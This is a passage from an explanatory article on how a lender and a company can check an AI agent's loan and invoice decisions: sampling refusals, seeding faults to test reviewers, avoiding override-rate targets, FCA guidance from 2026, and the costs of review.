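Under the same assumptions, staff would catch about 87 faults a day, about 25 fewer than the 112 they would catch if they spent all their time on escalated files. The difference would be smaller if the lender dropped the least suspicious flags first.

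In return, the lender learns from the random samples whether the flags work. The 80 percent in the example is an assumption, and a lender that reviewed only flagged files could not check it. If the assumption holds, with 700 files flagged, about 0.9 percent of the remaining files are faulty. If the random samples show that 2 percent of them are, the flags do no better than chance, and the lender should stop relying on them.

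### Why refusals need their own sample

Lenders usually judge their approvals by how many borrowers default. They can't judge refusals this way, because refused applicants have no loan to repay or default on.

As a result, an error that causes wrongful refusals can look like an improvement to a manager who watches only the default rate. Suppose the invented lender approves 7,000 loans a day and 210 of them eventually default, a rate of 3 percent. A software change then makes the agent count some car loans twice, so it refuses 300 applicants it would otherwise have approved. Of those, 285 would have repaid. The other 15 would have defaulted, so the lender now has 195 defaults on 6,700 loans, and its default rate falls to 2.9 percent.

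A single random sample may contain few refusals. If a lender refuses 5 percent of applicants, a sample of 100 files will include about five. A separate sample of 50 refusals a day gives the auditors 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. If 2 percent of those refusals rest on faulty records and the auditors catch 70 percent of the faulty ones, they will find about 14.

The auditor can't judge a refusal by waiting to see whether the applicant repays, so the auditor checks whether the records were right. This involves reading the pay slip and the credit report, and contacting the applicant if something is missing. The check should happen within days, because someone who needs a car to get to work will soon borrow elsewhere, perhaps at a higher rate. After the random sample, the lender could review additional applications that were refused for narrowly missing the limit, where one duplicate entry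 is most likely to have changed the result.

A lender could test this more directly by approving a few randomly chosen borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse and tracking whether they repay. This would provide the missing default figure, but it could harm people who can't afford the loan. A lender with a legal duty to assess affordability could struggle to defend the test.

### A scheme for supplier payments

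With supplier payments, unlike lending, wrongful rejections come to light by themselves. A supplier whose invoice is wrongly rejected will complain, but one who receives $4,800 twice has much less reason to call. The company therefore needs to sample only a few rejected invoices and should spend the rest of its audit time on payments it has made.

Suppose the company receives 5,000 invoices a month. The agent pays an invoice on its own if it comes from a known supplier, matches an order and is for less than $10,000. Staff do the following:

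| Case | What staff do | Cases a month | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | Approve before payment | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| New supplier or new bank details | Phone the supplier | 60 | 15 | 900 |
| Possible duplicate | Compare both invoices with the order | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Payments already made | Audit a random sample | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Supplier complains | Check the payment history | 20 | 15 | 300 |
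| Seeded faults | Review as usual | 5 | 10 | 50 |

This comes to 62.5 hours a month. Looking at every invoice for five minutes would take 417 hours.

A person should review new bank details even when the payment is small. A fraudster can write to the company in a supplier's name and ask it to use another account. The bank may be unable to recover the money, and the real supplier notices only when a payment fails to arrive. This case meets Ghanem's last criterion because an attacker has written the information the agent relies on. The reviewer should confirm the change by calling a number the company already has or has found independently, because a number in the message may belong to the fraudster.

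The $10,000 limit should apply to the total paid to a supplier in a week, or two invoices of $6,000 will get past it. Many of the possible duplicates will be false alarms, as they were for Glasgow's transport authority. Ten minutes seems reasonable when the employee has both invoices and the order on the same screen, but far too little if they have to ask a manager whether the cleaners came twice in October.

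### What makes a review real

All of these figures depend on the reviewer actually checking the agent's work. To check a home loan offer, the officer first needs a screen that shows the pay slip, the credit report and the consent form beside the agent's summary.

The officer should also record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. The officer could first read the documents and enter the income, the date of the pay slip, each debt and the date the consent expires. The screen would then display the agent's figures and highlight any differences. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and others in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to form their own view first. The lender can count how many decisions have such a record, but it should also examine the differences, because an officer who enters any plausible number to get to the next screen will have a complete record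 but figures that differ oddly from the agent's.

Review time is the condition lenders can most easily measure and are most tempted to cut. If a competent officer needs ten minutes and the queue allows three, Ghanem advises lenders to stop calling the review approval and treat the action as one the agent takes alone, within limits and subject to audit. This is uncomfortable for home loans, where the lender would have to hire more staff or make fewer offers, but it is more honest than having an officer sign after three minutes. The ICO likewise expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

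The officer needs the authority to hold one offer and, if several files show the same fault, to stop the agent. Ghanem recommends practising and timing this. A drill might reveal that the stop button leaves 400 offers queued for sending. The ICO says that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers, and that their job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect this.

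Officers also should not be penalized for working slowly. Asking an applicant for a new pay slip can delay a file by two days, and an officer whose bonus depends on completed files has a good reason not to ask. In the Zhejiang study, officers who were behind their colleagues in approvals contributed less profit per loan. The lender could track speed for the whole team and add staff when the queue grows. If one officer spends an hour on each file, seeded faults can help show whether the officer finds anything in the extra time.

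Reviewers also make mistakes, and an agent or a model may later learn from those mistakes. The ICO suggests logging what reviewers did and why, and having a way to reopen their decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer".

### Measuring reviewers with seeded faults

To test its reviewers, the lender might add ten invented applications a day to their queue, some with an old pay slip, some with a car loan listed under two lenders' names and some with an expired consent. Reviewers should know that the lender does this, but not which applications are invented. The system must remove these applications after review so that no offer goes out and no false record stays in the database.

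The lender needs about 81 faulty files to estimate a catch rate of about 70 percent to within ten points. At ten planted files a day, that takes less than two weeks for the whole team. Estimating a separate rate for each of the three faults would take about five weeks, and for each of the 21 officers about eight months, so the lender should be wary of judging individuals on a few planted files.

The ICO suggests a similar optional measure, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. Planting faults may also help reviewers stay attentive. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently right and more vigilant again when its reliability varied.

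But planted faults may be easier to spot than the agent's real ones. An employee who plants an error changes one figure, while the agent may write a convincing explanation to go with its mistake. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference with a ratio. In this setting, it is the share of the agent's own faults that reviewers miss, divided by the share of independently planted faults they miss. A ratio of 1 means reviewers and the agent fail independently, and a higher ratio means reviewers tend to miss the same things as the agent.

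Suppose the agent produces a fault in 2 percent of files and officers miss 30 percent of planted faults. If they missed real faults at the same rate, 0.6 percent of the files they passed on would still be faulty. A second team thoroughly rechecks a sample of those files and finds faults in 1.2 percent. That is twice the expected rate, so the officers miss 60 percent of real faults and catch only 40 percent, compared with 70 percent of planted ones.

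Ghanem advises changing the planted faults regularly, because people who know the test can learn to pass it. The test should also include similar files without faults, since an officer who queries everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Override rates, and why they should not be a target

Override rates are easier to collect because the lender already has them, but they mean little until the lender knows how often the agent is wrong. If a thorough audit shows that 2 percent of the agent's recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrides 0.5 percent of them has caught at most a quarter of the errors. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process.

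A higher override rate is harder to interpret. An officer who overrides 2 percent of recommendations may have caught every error or changed only sound decisions. The lender also has to assess ordinary and escalated files separately, because errors are much more common among escalated files. An override rate of 2 percent that looks acceptable for ordinary files would be worryingly low for escalated ones.

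A target override rate can lead officers to reverse sound decisions or ignore faults, even when the target matches the agent's error rate. If both are 2 percent, an officer who reviews 1,000 files and finds only 5 of the 20 errors would have to override 15 sound decisions to meet the target. The officer's override rate would then match the error rate, although 15 errors went uncorrected. Another officer who had already made 20 overrides would have a reason to ignore the next fault.

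The target would spoil the seeded test too. Officers who are short of the target will query anything slightly odd, so they will catch more planted faults, and the lender may conclude that they have become more observant. If the lender also uses overrides to estimate how often the agent errs, the estimate will settle at 2 percent whether the agent gets better or worse. The override log, with a reason for each entry, is more useful as a list of cases to examine.

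### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

British lenders can now compare their arrangements with some official guidance. On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and the schemes in which firms test AI with its support. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds no special rules for AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance helps firms apply existing rules, which they had found difficult. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

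The examples cover three areas. The first is the treatment of vulnerable customers and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The lender's samples of refusals and its objection route fit here. The second is governance and accountability, which includes the named executive who sets the lender's thresholds. The third is operational resilience, which includes the lender's ability to return to manual review.

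*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) repeats a press summary of the regulator's findings, which lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports failings at more than 200 companies and quotes lawyers who warn of tougher supervision and enforcement. Neither the summary nor the figure shows how many of those firms had reviewers who missed errors.

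Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance helps. Latham & Watkins tells firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the regulator's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify those expectations, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). If he is right, lenders will have to decide for themselves whether ten minutes a file is enough. Records of seeded tests and audits would be better evidence for a supervisor than a policy promising human oversight.

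The FCA followed this on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that it warns firms they must communicate transparently. That would support a refusal notice like Mei Lau's, which named the income the agent had left out.

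The FCA doesn't seem to expect people to approve everything. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance describes a gradual shift from people performing tasks to people setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. This is close to Ghanem's envelope combined with an audit.

### Do these reviews cost more than the errors?

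A lender could object that this work costs more than the faults it prevents. Suppose an officer costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $10. Many faults don't affect the decision, so assume that correcting a fault changes the result in one case out of four.

| | Random file | Escalated file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the file is faulty | 2% | 16% |
| Chance that review catches a fault | 1.4% | 11.2% |
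| Cost per fault caught | $714 | $89 |
| Cost per decision changed | $2,857 | $357 |

Reviewing escalated files pays for itself if a wrong decision costs more than $357 on average, which seems likely for most loans. Reviewing every home loan offer costs $2,857 per decision changed, but the loss on one home loan that the borrower can't repay may be many times higher. Comparing 100 possible duplicate payments a month costs $1,000, so catching a single duplicate of $4,800 more than covers the cost.

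The objection holds against requiring staff to approve every decision. Once staff have reviewed the 1,000 most suspicious files, the other 9,000 contain only 40 faults. Reviewing those files too would cost $90,000 a day and catch 28 of the faults. That is $3,214 per fault caught and almost $13,000 per decision changed, which is too much to spend on a loan of a few thousand dollars.

Audits need a different calculation because they are valuable for finding the cause of an error. With the software update that makes the agent misread 50 permissions a day, a daily audit of 100 files would catch the first case after about three and a half days on average, while an audit every 60 working days would let 3,000 cases build up. The daily audit costs $60,000 over those 60 days. If one such problem occurs in that time and the lender uses the first case found to trace the cause, the daily audit prevents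 about 2,800 faults at roughly $21 each. It prevents far fewer if the auditor only corrects that one permission, or if no such problem occurs that quarter.

Random review is hardest to justify financially for refusals. The lender may lose only a few hundred dollars of profit when it turns away a creditworthy borrower, much less than the $2,857 it costs to find and change such a decision by random review. A lender that counted only its own money would skip random review of refusals unless it suspected that the wrongful ones had a common cause. Its accounts don't include the applicant's losses, such as a more expensive loan elsewhere or a home she couldn't buy.
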